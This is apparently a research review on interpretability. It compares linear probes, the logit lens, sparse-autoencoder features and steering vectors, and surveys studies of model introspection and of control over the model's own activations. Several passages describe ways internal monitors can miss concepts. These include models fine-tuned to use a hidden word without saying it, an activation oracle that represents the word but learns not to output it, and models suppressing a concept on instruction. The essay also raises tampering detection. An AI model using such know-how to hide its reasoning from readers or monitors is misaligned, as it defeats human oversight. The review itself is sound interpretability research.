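Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied *function vectors*, which make a model do a task without examples in the prompt. Nadaf built the vector for naming capitals by averaging the model's states over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without them. The study covers 12 tasks and six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Its reader is the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate state. Nadaf checked whether the right answer was among the ten most likely next tokens. The lens has no trained weights of its own, so training cannot leak information about the experiment into it.

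In one Mistral model, steering changed the model's behaviour and raised the lens's success rate on object colours from 1.2% to 91.8%. In the base Llama model, steering produced the right capital in 88.0% of cases, but the lens's success rate was at most 7.8% at any layer. Nadaf concludes that the Llama steering vectors act in ways the lens cannot detect, such as by changing attention.

A simpler explanation may be that the two measures were scored differently. Nadaf counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but used the lens to check only the first. At the last layer, the lens computes the model's actual prediction for the next token, so it would show the capital if the steered model named it straight away. The model may have produced another word before the capital, or started the name with a different token from the one Nadaf checked.

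The lens also tests for an answer, such as "Paris", whereas the vector may encode the task of naming a capital. A reader trained to detect the task might have responded. In ten combinations of task and model, steering worked but the lens could not find the answer in unsteered states. A small nonlinear probe could decode the answer in five of them, according to the conference version of *Steerable but Not Decodable*. An unchanged reading is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent unless the same reader has detected that concept in similar states.

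### Detection without correction

In research on hallucinations (fluent but false answers), the probe and the output measure both concern whether an answer is right. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was wrong, and the best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. They then steered along the difference between the average states for right and wrong answers, at the probe's best layer and at the last position before the answer. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model, direction and strength they tried.

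Because the probe's score is linear, adding this vector must have changed it at the edited position. The experiment is therefore one of the cases in which the score changes but the model's behaviour does not. This change in score adds no evidence, because it follows from arithmetic alone.

Roy and colleagues offer two explanations. The direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or an edit at one layer and one position may be too weak. The second is more plausible because steering corrected no wrong answers at all. At the accuracies they report, the seven models gave about 2,400 wrong answers between them. If steering had changed many of these, a few should have become right by luck, even though half of the steering strengths pushed the wrong way.

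It's also possible that the models use the signal for something other than finding the right answer. A state may indicate that the model doesn't know who won a match but not contain the winner's name, and steering along the signal's direction can't supply the name. An experiment by Sadeghi and Becker supports this idea. They steered three models towards "unknown" on questions about obscure facts, with "I don't know" as a permitted answer. When a model had no right answer and its wrong answers varied from sample to sample, steering increased abstentions by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 for a random vector. When the model kept repeating the same wrong answer, the increase was only 2 to 5 points.

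Steering rarely corrected errors, though. Sadeghi and Becker looked at wrong answers for which the model had given the right answer in at least one of five other samples. Steering corrected 3% to 11% of these, and a random vector corrected 6% to 9%. A study that counted only corrections would have missed the direction's strong effect on abstention.

In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, Roy and colleagues' probes also did worse as detectors than a simple measure of the model's confidence in the words it produced. For Pythia-6.9B, the probe's AUROC was 0.660 and the confidence measure's was 0.761. Unlike the confidence measure, the probe can be used before the model has written anything.

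### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

A probe's direction may also steer badly because the best direction for reading a concept differs from the best one for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best steering directions lie closer to the difference of averages, Δ, than the best probes do (see the theory section).

The same result held at other layers, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The separation remained when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering. They could also predict where the best steering directions would lie by assuming that only the part of a push that lies along Δ affects behaviour.

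The exact position of the best steering direction is less certain. For sentiment, a direction between the best probe and Δ steered 27% to 56% more strongly than Δ on new data, but with matched texts this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The study covers directions computed from a formula, and logistic regression on limited data can find different ones. Even so, a researcher who wants to both detect and change a concept will probably need two directions.

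Bourrel and colleagues checked whether the layers where a probe works best are also the best layers to steer. The correlation was 0.004 for sex in Whisper and 0.64 for age in HuBERT, so probe performance helps identify the best steering layer in some cases but not in others.

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, ICML 2026) reports a larger test with a different kind of reader, the features of a sparse autoencoder. The test covered steering vectors for 950 concepts, built with four methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. If a vector for "ocean" encodes the ocean, the autoencoder's "ocean" feature should be prominent when the vector is broken down into features. Shukla found the right feature among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

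Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were nearly orthogonal to the autoencoder's features for their concepts. Vectors computed directly from activations seemed to match the autoencoder's features better, but they mostly matched features for formatting and syntax.

At the edited layer, a linear reader with the same direction as the "ocean" feature would hardly respond to a vector at right angles to that direction, however much the vector made the model talk about the sea. But such a low rate may also reflect problems with the autoencoder. It learns to break down whole states, so a steering vector, which is a difference between states, is an unfamiliar input. The concept may also be spread over several features, or the feature labelled "ocean" may be a poor match for the word. The test is strong evidence that these vectors and features don't match, but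 it doesn't establish which of them represents the concept.

### Whether behaviour should judge the reader

A reader needs some check outside its own training data, but the model's behaviour often cannot provide it, because very different edits can have the same effect on behaviour. This is a problem for the view that researchers should settle all these disagreements by trusting the behaviour. On that view, an internal score matters only if it tells us something about what the model will do, which researchers can observe without training a probe, and a reader is wrong whenever its score changes and the behaviour does not.

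Suppose a researcher measures behaviour by one number, such as the gap between the model's scores for two answers. Let g be the gradient of this gap, which gives its rate of change with each entry of the state. A small edit αv changes the gap by about α(g·v). If u is at right angles to g, then

g·(v + u) = g·v,

so v and v + u have the same effect on the gap. In a state with 4,096 entries there are 4,095 independent choices of u. The reader's score, however, changes by an extra α(w·u). With g = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) both change the gap by 1, but they change the reader's score by 1 and 6.

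*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) extends this argument to the whole output. It approximates the change in all next-token scores as αJv, where J is a matrix of derivatives. If Ju = 0, the outputs cannot be used to tell v from v + u. This version of the argument is less secure, because J differs from prompt to prompt and there may be no nonzero u for which Ju = 0 on every prompt.

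The experiments used two models and five traits, including formality and politeness. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed text classifiers' ratings of the outputs by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. In a separate test, however, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, on prompts of the same kind as those used to derive the steering vector. Two sentiment vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54) differed in effect by only 0.19 standard deviations, possibly because neither changed the sentiment much.

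The outputs still differed. Adding to v a vector u of equal length, at right angles to it, shifted the next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as steering with v had. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector shifted the scores even more, and the first shift was 0.47 to 0.73 times the second. But a random vector is about √2 times as far from v as v + u is, so geometry alone predicts a ratio of about 0.71. The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the theory does, which is that the classifiers could not distinguish many edits that produced different next-token scores. This still matters because steering studies often rely on ratings from such classifiers.

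*Causality ≠ Invariance* (ICLR 2026) provides separate evidence that a vector can drive a task without being a general representation of its concept. Function vectors from open-ended questions were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions about the same concept. A largely different set of attention heads represented the concept consistently across formats.

The same argument applies to readers, since a reader's score, w·h, is also a single number that many different states share. A reader has the advantage that labelled text ties its score to a named concept, whereas a change in behaviour could have many internal causes.

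Another problem with the objection is that a state may contain a concept that the model doesn't use in the task. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the *realisation effect*, the finding that people take more risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. From 756 pairs of prompts, they computed a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separates open accounts from settled ones, and it also separated them on new prompts. They then steered along this direction while the model chose a wager and rated its willingness to take risks. The median change in both the wager and the rating was zero at every steering strength. The average wager rose slightly whether they steered towards "settled" or towards "open".

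If the reader were judged by the model's behaviour, it would fail here despite working on new text. But the steering may have been ineffective. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model to classify each scenario, steering raised the share of "realised" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and accuracy stayed near chance. The result could therefore mean that the model doesn't use the concept for betting, or that the direction has little effect on anything.

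Choosing readers by their effect on behaviour would also favour worse detectors. For truthfulness in Sadeghi and Becker's models, it would select directions at or near Δ, which detects truthfulness in ordinary text less well than the best probes do.

Even when a probe's score agrees with the model's behaviour, both may track something other than the named concept. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* argues that probes for "correctness" track the probability the model assigns to an answer. The researchers trained some probes on questions where the model preferred the correct answer and others on questions where it preferred a wrong one, always with the correct answer as the positive label. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the first group chose answers more accurately than a baseline that ranks answers by their average token probability, and the second group chose less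 accurately than the baseline.

They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one to which the model gave the higher probability. On a set of science questions, such a probe for Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline, although its training data contained no correct answers.

Steering followed the same pattern. In Gemma-3-4B, steering with one fixed "correctness" vector favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, whether it was correct or wrong. On questions that a model usually gets right, the probe and the steering would therefore seem to confirm each other. Telling correctness apart from probability requires questions where the model prefers a wrong answer.

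### Which claims need which evidence

A claim about what a state contains, such as "the edited state contains the concept of ocean", needs a reading of that state. The model's behaviour can support the claim, but a model may produce text about the sea for other reasons, and its output may not mention a concept that is present in the state. The reading needs placebo edits and a reader independent of the added vector. Otherwise, it may only confirm that the researcher added something.

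Claims about control can be tested on the model's behaviour alone. A company can tell from the transcripts or answers whether steering makes a speech recogniser fairer or a chatbot more accurate, but a rise in a probe's score doesn't establish either. The score can still help explain why steering failed. For example, the Wav2Vec2 result at the final layer suggests that later layers had largely undone the shift.

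Claiming that an edit changed the model's behaviour by adding the concept requires both the reader's score and a measure of behaviour. It also requires evidence that the model uses the concept, for instance from removing it, and evidence that the edit did not work through a pathway that ordinary text never activates. A company that wants to use a reader to detect tampering also needs to measure behaviour to establish that the tampering worked, and to check the reader's score to establish whether the monitor would have noticed.

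The reading and the behaviour might change on different texts, so a rise in both averages doesn't show that they change together. Walsh and Barkett illustrate this problem with unsteered prompts. A reading one standard deviation higher was associated with a wager about 84 Swiss francs larger, but the difference fell to about 5 francs once they accounted for the type of prompt. Within matched pairs of prompts, the correlation between the change in the reading and the change in the wager was only 0.07.

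The same comparison is possible for steered texts only if the score is read at a later layer, because steering raises every text's score by the same amount at the injection layer.

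## Studies of injected concepts and instructed thoughts

Some researchers study whether a language model can report on its own internal state. In these experiments, the model outputs a claim about that state, such as "I notice a thought about the ocean", which can be right or wrong. To check the claim, the researchers need evidence of the state's content that is independent of the model's answer. A linear probe could provide this evidence if its scores are reliable on the states being studied.

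These studies use two main designs. In an *injection* experiment, the researcher adds a concept vector to the model's activations and asks whether the model notices anything. The researcher knows which vector was added but not how later layers changed it, and the resulting state may be unlike any that text produces. In an *instruction* experiment, the prompt tells the model to think of a word while it writes an unrelated sentence. Nobody edits the activations, so the model computes every state normally. But the word is in the prompt, and attention can carry it into later states whether or not the model follows the instruction.

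### Thinking of a word while writing something else

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In another condition, the prompt told them not to think about the word. Lindsey measured how closely the models' states on the sentence's tokens aligned with a concept vector for the word. As in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, this vector comes from the model's state at the end of "Tell me about {word}".

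In some layers, the states were more closely aligned with the vector when the prompt said to think about the word than when it said not to. Every model tested showed this pattern, and offering a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to a direct instruction. Both prompts contain the word, so its presence alone can't explain the difference, though it could explain why the alignment stayed above baseline even when the prompt said not to think about the word.

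Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, turned the experiment into a benchmark in August 2026 and ran it on 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They used 50 neutral sentences and ten concepts, such as bread and lightning, and kept only the trials in which the model copied the sentence almost exactly. Lindsey had measured the cosine between the state and the vector. Kowalski and colleagues measured the projection, which also depends on the length of the state:

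p = ‖h‖ · cos(h, v).

They averaged p over the tokens of each sentence, then computed an effect size for each concept and layer,

d′ = (m₁ − m₀) / σ₀,

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages over the 50 sentences with and without the instruction, and σ₀ is the standard deviation across sentences without it. If the projection for "bread" averages 100 without the instruction, with a standard deviation of 10, and the instruction raises the average to 160, then d′ is 6. If both sets of scores are bell-shaped and equally spread, a d′ of 0.74 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70, a d′ of 1.38 to about 0.84, and a d′ of 6 to almost 1.

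The table gives results for five of the models. The second column is d′ for "think about", and the third is how far "do not think about" lowered the projection below the uninstructed level, also in d′ units. The fourth column is explained below.

| Model | "Think about" | "Do not think about" | Order of four intensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6V 106B | 16.06 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
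| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The figures for "think about" and "do not think about" come from whichever layer gives the largest average effect. Kowalski and colleagues warn that this choice makes the score positive even if the instruction does nothing, so the GPT-OSS figure is weak evidence of any effect. For most of the other models, the effect of "think about" is too large for this to matter. Model size does not predict the overall score for control well. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score, and several of the newest models were near the bottom.

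The fourth column gives the rank correlation between the projection and the intensity the prompt requested. Each prompt told the model to think about the concept at one of four levels, such as "at intensity 3 out of 4". The prompts differ only in one digit, so the presence of the concept word can't explain why the projection rises with the requested level. But telling Mistral Small 3.1 24B to think "intensely" made the projection smaller, so the result doesn't extend to every way of asking for more.

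The effect of "think about" lies mostly in the second half of the network, and in 19 of the 25 models it peaks in the last 15% of the layers. It is strongest on punctuation and on words like "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that copying the sentence places few demands on the state at these tokens, which leaves more room for unrelated content. Models can partly control when the concept appears, particularly if the prompt asks for it at the end of the sentence, but no model concentrates the concept at a certain layer when the prompt asks for it only there.

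When told not to think about a word, Lindsey's models stayed above baseline, while most of Kowalski and colleagues' models fell roughly to baseline. The choice of measure may explain part of this difference. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the cosine stayed above baseline under "do not think about", but the states became shorter, which brought the projection back down. For example, if the cosine rises by a fifth and the length falls by a sixth, the projection doesn't change. A linear reader's dot product w·h also depends on the length of the state, so it can miss a change in direction too.

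An instruction might also raise the projections for many concepts at once. Kowalski and colleagues checked for this in Gemma 3 27B while the model factored polynomials. They took the rise in the projection for the instructed concept and subtracted the average rise for 29 other concepts. The corrected effect was positive, though on the hardest of five difficulty levels its interval included zero. The projections for the other concepts rose as the problems became harder, so without this control some of that rise would have looked like thoughts of the instructed concept.

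In *Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026), Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma-3-27B, which accepts images as well as text. The model wrote the same sentence, "This is a photo of a Y", about a picture of Y while the prompt told it either to imagine another object X or not to think about X. Between layers 37 and 61, the model's states were more closely aligned with the vector for X under the "imagine" instruction than under the "don't think" instruction for 95% to 99% of the 150 concepts. For an unrelated control concept Z, the figure was 35% to 59%.

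These results are good evidence that an instruction can strengthen a word's direction in states from an unrelated sentence. They don't establish that the model is thinking about the word in any richer sense. The instruction may only change how strongly attention draws on the word in the prompt, or how ready the model is to write it. The late peak in most models fits the second possibility, because the last layers prepare the output.

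### What a reader trained on ordinary text would add

The main results of all three studies are measurements of alignment with a vector drawn from short prompts. An effect size of 14 means that the instruction had a large effect compared with the variation among neutral sentences, but it does not show that the state resembles one from a text about bread. In the earlier example, the instruction raised the projection from 100 to 160, but a passage about baking might score 170 or 1,000. A probe trained on ordinary text would give a more useful scale, because the researcher could express the change as a share of the gap between the two classes of text.

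A probe trained on ordinary text would also make low scores easier to interpret. GPT-OSS 120B may score low because it hardly responds to the instruction, or because the "Tell me about bread" vector is a poor measure of bread in that model. Kowalski and colleagues also suggest that newer models may control their activations in ways their benchmark doesn't capture. If the probe detected bread while GPT-OSS processed an ordinary recipe, but not while it followed the instruction, a poor measure would be a less likely explanation.

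The vector comes from the end of "Tell me about bread", where the model is about to write an answer about bread, so the vector may also partly measure readiness to use the word. A researcher could instead train a probe on passages about loaves, dough and bakeries that never contain the word "bread". But this probe would still respond to whatever attention carries over from the prompt, so it would need the "do not think about" comparison too.

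In a side experiment on nine models, Kowalski and colleagues trained probes on independent text. The probes detected the concept in nearly every "think about" trial in all but the two newest architectures. They read each concept at the layer where it was easiest to detect, so the test was not fully blind.

A probe trained on text may also miss a concept that the model takes from an image. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues computed vectors for 150 objects, one set from text and another from pictures. At layer 13 of Gemma-3-27B, the text vector closest to a picture vector belonged to the same object only 4% of the time. This rose to 33% at layer 37 and 67% at layer 53. A "dog" probe trained on text at an early layer might therefore give a low score when the model is shown a photograph of a dog.

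### Reports of an injected concept

In the main injection experiment, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations and asks whether it detects one. To succeed, the model must coherently answer yes, name the concept, and report the injection before writing the concept's name, because otherwise it could infer the injection from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

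These figures treat the name of the injected vector as the correct answer. That is reasonable when the vector makes the model write about the named word, but nobody knows the correct answer for other vectors. Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials with random vectors, although these had to be longer than the concept vectors that worked best. It detected reversed concept vectors about as often as normal ones. The words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no obvious pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made them up but can't rule out that some were accurate.

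Readers for a large set of concepts could help check a model's reports. If a random vector raised the "mirror" reader's score at a later layer more than any other reader's, and the model reported "mirror", the report would be more credible. Readers could also help when a model fails to report an injected concept. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 once denied detecting a thought and then wrote "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed", which shows that the injection had an effect. When the denial contains no such clue, only a reading can show whether the concept was still present when the model answered.

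Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected concepts into six models. With a blank grey image, Gemma-3-27B detected the injection in 44.7% of trials. In 34.7%, it also named the object correctly and didn't claim to see it. It gave three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection, and none for random vectors of the same relative strength. To check whether the injection simply made the model say the word, they ran a steering baseline that asked for the first word that came to mind. The model gave the exact word in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when asked about injected thoughts. None of the other five models demonstrably beat the baseline, although one couldn't follow the baseline prompt.

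Gemma-3-27B stopped reporting injections when it was asked about the injection before it was asked what was in the image. Adding a second vector at layer 45, built from the difference between states that led to "yes" and states that led to "no", raised the rate of correct reports on new concepts from zero to 38.7%, so the concept had still been in the model when it failed to report it. With a third prompt, the second vector produced many more "yes" answers, but only 2.7% of reports were correct, and in about half of the trials the model claimed to see the injected object. A probe for the object could have detected its presence without a second intervention, but it could not have determined whether the model would describe the object as a thought or as part of the image.

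In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel question what a model's report of an injection means. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept but nobody alters its activations. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt, so the reports may be a response to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues also note that a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is too long could detect many injections.

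Researchers could improve this comparison by using a text-trained probe to check that the prompt and the injection raise the concept's score by similar amounts. If the prompt raised it much more, the stronger signal might explain the model's mistakes. Even with matched scores, the states could still differ in any direction the probe doesn't measure.

### How strong an injection is

The studies define strength in different ways, so their numbers aren't comparable. Lindsey multiplies the concept vector by a factor such as 2. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues first scale the vector to length 1, then add it at a fraction α of the length of the token's state:

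h → h + α‖h‖v.

The choice matters because vectors and states grow at different rates through the network. In Gemma-3-27B, the average unscaled concept vector has a length of 289 at layer 21 and 5,784 at layer 41, while a typical state has a length of 16,343 at layer 21 and 51,138 at layer 41. A concept vector scaled to twice its length would therefore be about 3.5% as long as the state at layer 21 but about 23% as long at layer 41. This difference in relative length could by itself produce part of an apparent difference between layers.

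Even with relative scaling, injections of equal strength can have different effects. Gemma-3-27B never reported random vectors at α = 0.2 and layer 37, but at the image-token positions it reported them in up to 46% of trials when α was 0.8. By contrast, when vectors computed from pictures were injected at those positions at layer 21, the model said it saw the object in about half of the trials and almost never reported an injection.

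### Removing the vector before the question

If the researcher is still adding the vector while the model answers, a probe reading at the edited positions partly measures the added vector. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues avoid this in *Latent Introspection* (February 2026) by removing the vector before they ask the question.

In one study, researchers injected one of nine concepts into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed a fixed first exchange. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The information the model had stored about earlier tokens for attention to use still carried the effects of the injection. The vector was not added directly to the states at the question, so any effect there had to arrive through attention.

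When the prompt contained only the question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to just 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The injection also had almost no effect on factual questions with clear answers, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Some of the effect may therefore be a general shift towards "yes" when the model is uncertain.

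Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also read the intermediate layers with the logit lens. The difference between trials with and without an injection appeared around layer 48 and was largest between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100%. The difference then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. The model's answers to the plain question alone would have shown almost no effect. But the lens measures a tendency to say "yes", so it can't show whether the state contains the injected concept.

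The researchers addressed this in a second test by asking the model to choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. They measured the *mutual information* between the injected and chosen concepts, which is 0 bits if the choice is unrelated to the injection and 3.17 bits if it is always right. With the document, it was 1.05 bits for the main wording of the question, and the best of 24 combinations of wording and document reached 1.66 bits. With that combination, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

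This is strong evidence that information about some concepts survives after the vector is gone. The model could produce this result without monitoring its own states, because the list names the concepts, and the remaining effect of an injected "death" vector may make that entry more likely to be chosen. A probe trained on ordinary text, applied to the question's tokens before the list appears, would test whether the concept is present before the model reads its name. It could also explain the failures. If the "cats" probe detected nothing at those tokens, the effect of the injection had probably faded, whereas a high score would mean that the concept was available to the model but the model didn't choose it.

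The effect of the document also depends on the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered the average accuracy on trials with and without an injection from 75.2% to 37.9%. A low rate of self-report may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's state.

### Comparing a probe with the model's own report

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) compared what a probe could find with what the model reported. The researchers gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector at every token of one of them. The model then had to name the altered sentence, and a linear probe had to identify it from the model's state at the last token of the prompt.

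Half of the injected vectors in this comparison represented concepts and half were random. The researchers scaled each vector v to length 1 and added it at a multiple of the typical state length r at that layer:

h → h + αrv,

where r is the median length of the states on the tokens of nine ordinary sentences. In the main comparison, α was 4. A vector that long, at right angles to the state, leaves the original contents at only about 24% of their usual size after the next normalisation step. The altered states are therefore far from natural ones.

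After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe at layer 24 identified the sentence in 98.3% of trials, while the model's own accuracy was at chance (11.1%). In the released base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

The researchers trained this probe on altered states, which is reasonable here because they know which sentence they altered. But the probe finds the location of an edit. Its score does not measure which concept the state contains, and the random vectors had no concept.

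Early in training, the probe is more accurate than the model's answers, but this doesn't prove that the model had information its answers didn't reflect. The probe learned from 288 labelled trials in each round of cross-validation, while the model was given no labelled examples. The model also may not have understood the question after so little training. In the released model, the probe and the model's answers are both accurate, but the model may use a different signal from the one the probe found.

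In the main setting, the probe identified the altered sentence in 37.2% of trials in a network with random, untrained weights, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. In another experiment, without instructions or a question, they added random vectors at eight times the typical length to three untrained networks. A probe found the altered sentence in 31.5% of trials immediately after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens, compared with about 11% in controls without an injection. A trace that a probe can read may therefore be a by-product of the architecture, and does not necessarily mean that the model has learned to represent anything about its own state.

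### Self-reports that the text alone can explain

Researchers have also derived labels from a model's internal state and asked the model to predict them. In one version of this method, Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to detect ethical violations in short descriptions of actions, then labelled each description by whether its probe score was high or low. They gave a model a series of labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. Success seemed to show that the model had access to its own activations.

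Singh and colleagues argue that a model could succeed just by recognising which actions are wrong. They tested this by shuffling the ethical labels before training the probe. The new probe still defines a direction in the model's states and gives every description a score, but the score no longer follows the ethical content. The models' accuracy fell to about the level of always guessing the more common label.

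Shuffled labels usually test whether a probe can fit noise, but here they create a new probe reading for the model to report. The result shows that the original success doesn't require access to the activations, not that the models lack such access. A model with some access to its states could still fail, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a few examples and the model may have no use for it.

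Ji-An and colleagues also used labels from principal components. Singh and colleagues trained a probe to predict these labels from only the average of the input's layer-0 vectors. With the same number of training examples, the probe predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

They found a similar result for a task that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues introduced in 2026. In this task, a prompt contradicts a fact that the model has learned, for instance by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The labels divide the strength of one of the two beliefs in the model's states into three groups, and the model has to predict the group from examples. A probe given only the layer-0 vectors for "France" and "Rome" was at least as accurate as the model:

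| Model | Belief | Model's prediction | Input-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | The learned fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3-70B | The prompt's claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3-27B | The learned fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3-27B | The prompt's claim | 42% | 50% |

This second comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it was trained on data from 450 cases while the model had 30 examples in its prompt. It still shows that much of the label can be predicted from two names. An input-only probe is therefore a useful control for any study of self-report, especially studies of instructed thoughts. If a simple classifier can predict the reader's score from the prompt, the model can report that score correctly without access to its own states.

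### A concept that a describing model fails to name

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026) tests oracles on the models mentioned earlier, which the researchers had fine-tuned to use a hidden word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. The oracle receives activations from one of these models and has to name the hidden word.

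An oracle trained on activations from the "leaf" model was unusually bad at naming "leaf", although one would expect it to be especially good. For models trained only to give clues about their word, an oracle trained on the unmodified model named the hidden word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word did so in 71% of cases, and those trained on a model with the same word in only 35%. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as hidden words, the "leaf" oracle still gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf".

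To find out whether the word was missing from the oracle, the researchers trained linear probes on the oracle's states. When the activations came from a model giving a clue, the probes at a late layer identified which of five words was the hidden word with about 93% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance, and accuracy was almost the same for the original oracle. But when the researchers applied the output layer to the "leaf" oracle's late states, the word "leaf" had a median rank of 8,788 among the possible tokens, compared with 3 for the original oracle.

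The researchers conclude that the oracle still represents the word but has learned not to output it. However, the earlier objection applies here too, since this paper's probes could have learned to recognise which fine-tuned model the activations came from instead of the word.

Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 restored more of the hidden word's probability than undoing it in any other range of layers. This provides some independent evidence, since it shows that the changes in those layers help cause the failure. But the changes might do so by removing the word, leaving only the trace of the source model for the later probe to detect.

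A "leaf" reader trained on text could help decide between these explanations. If the researchers trained it on the oracle's states while the oracle processed ordinary passages about leaves and about other subjects, it could not learn the traces of the fine-tuned models. A high score from this reader when the oracle failed to output "leaf" would support the researchers' conclusion. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the oracle may represent a word extracted from another model's activations differently from a word in a text.
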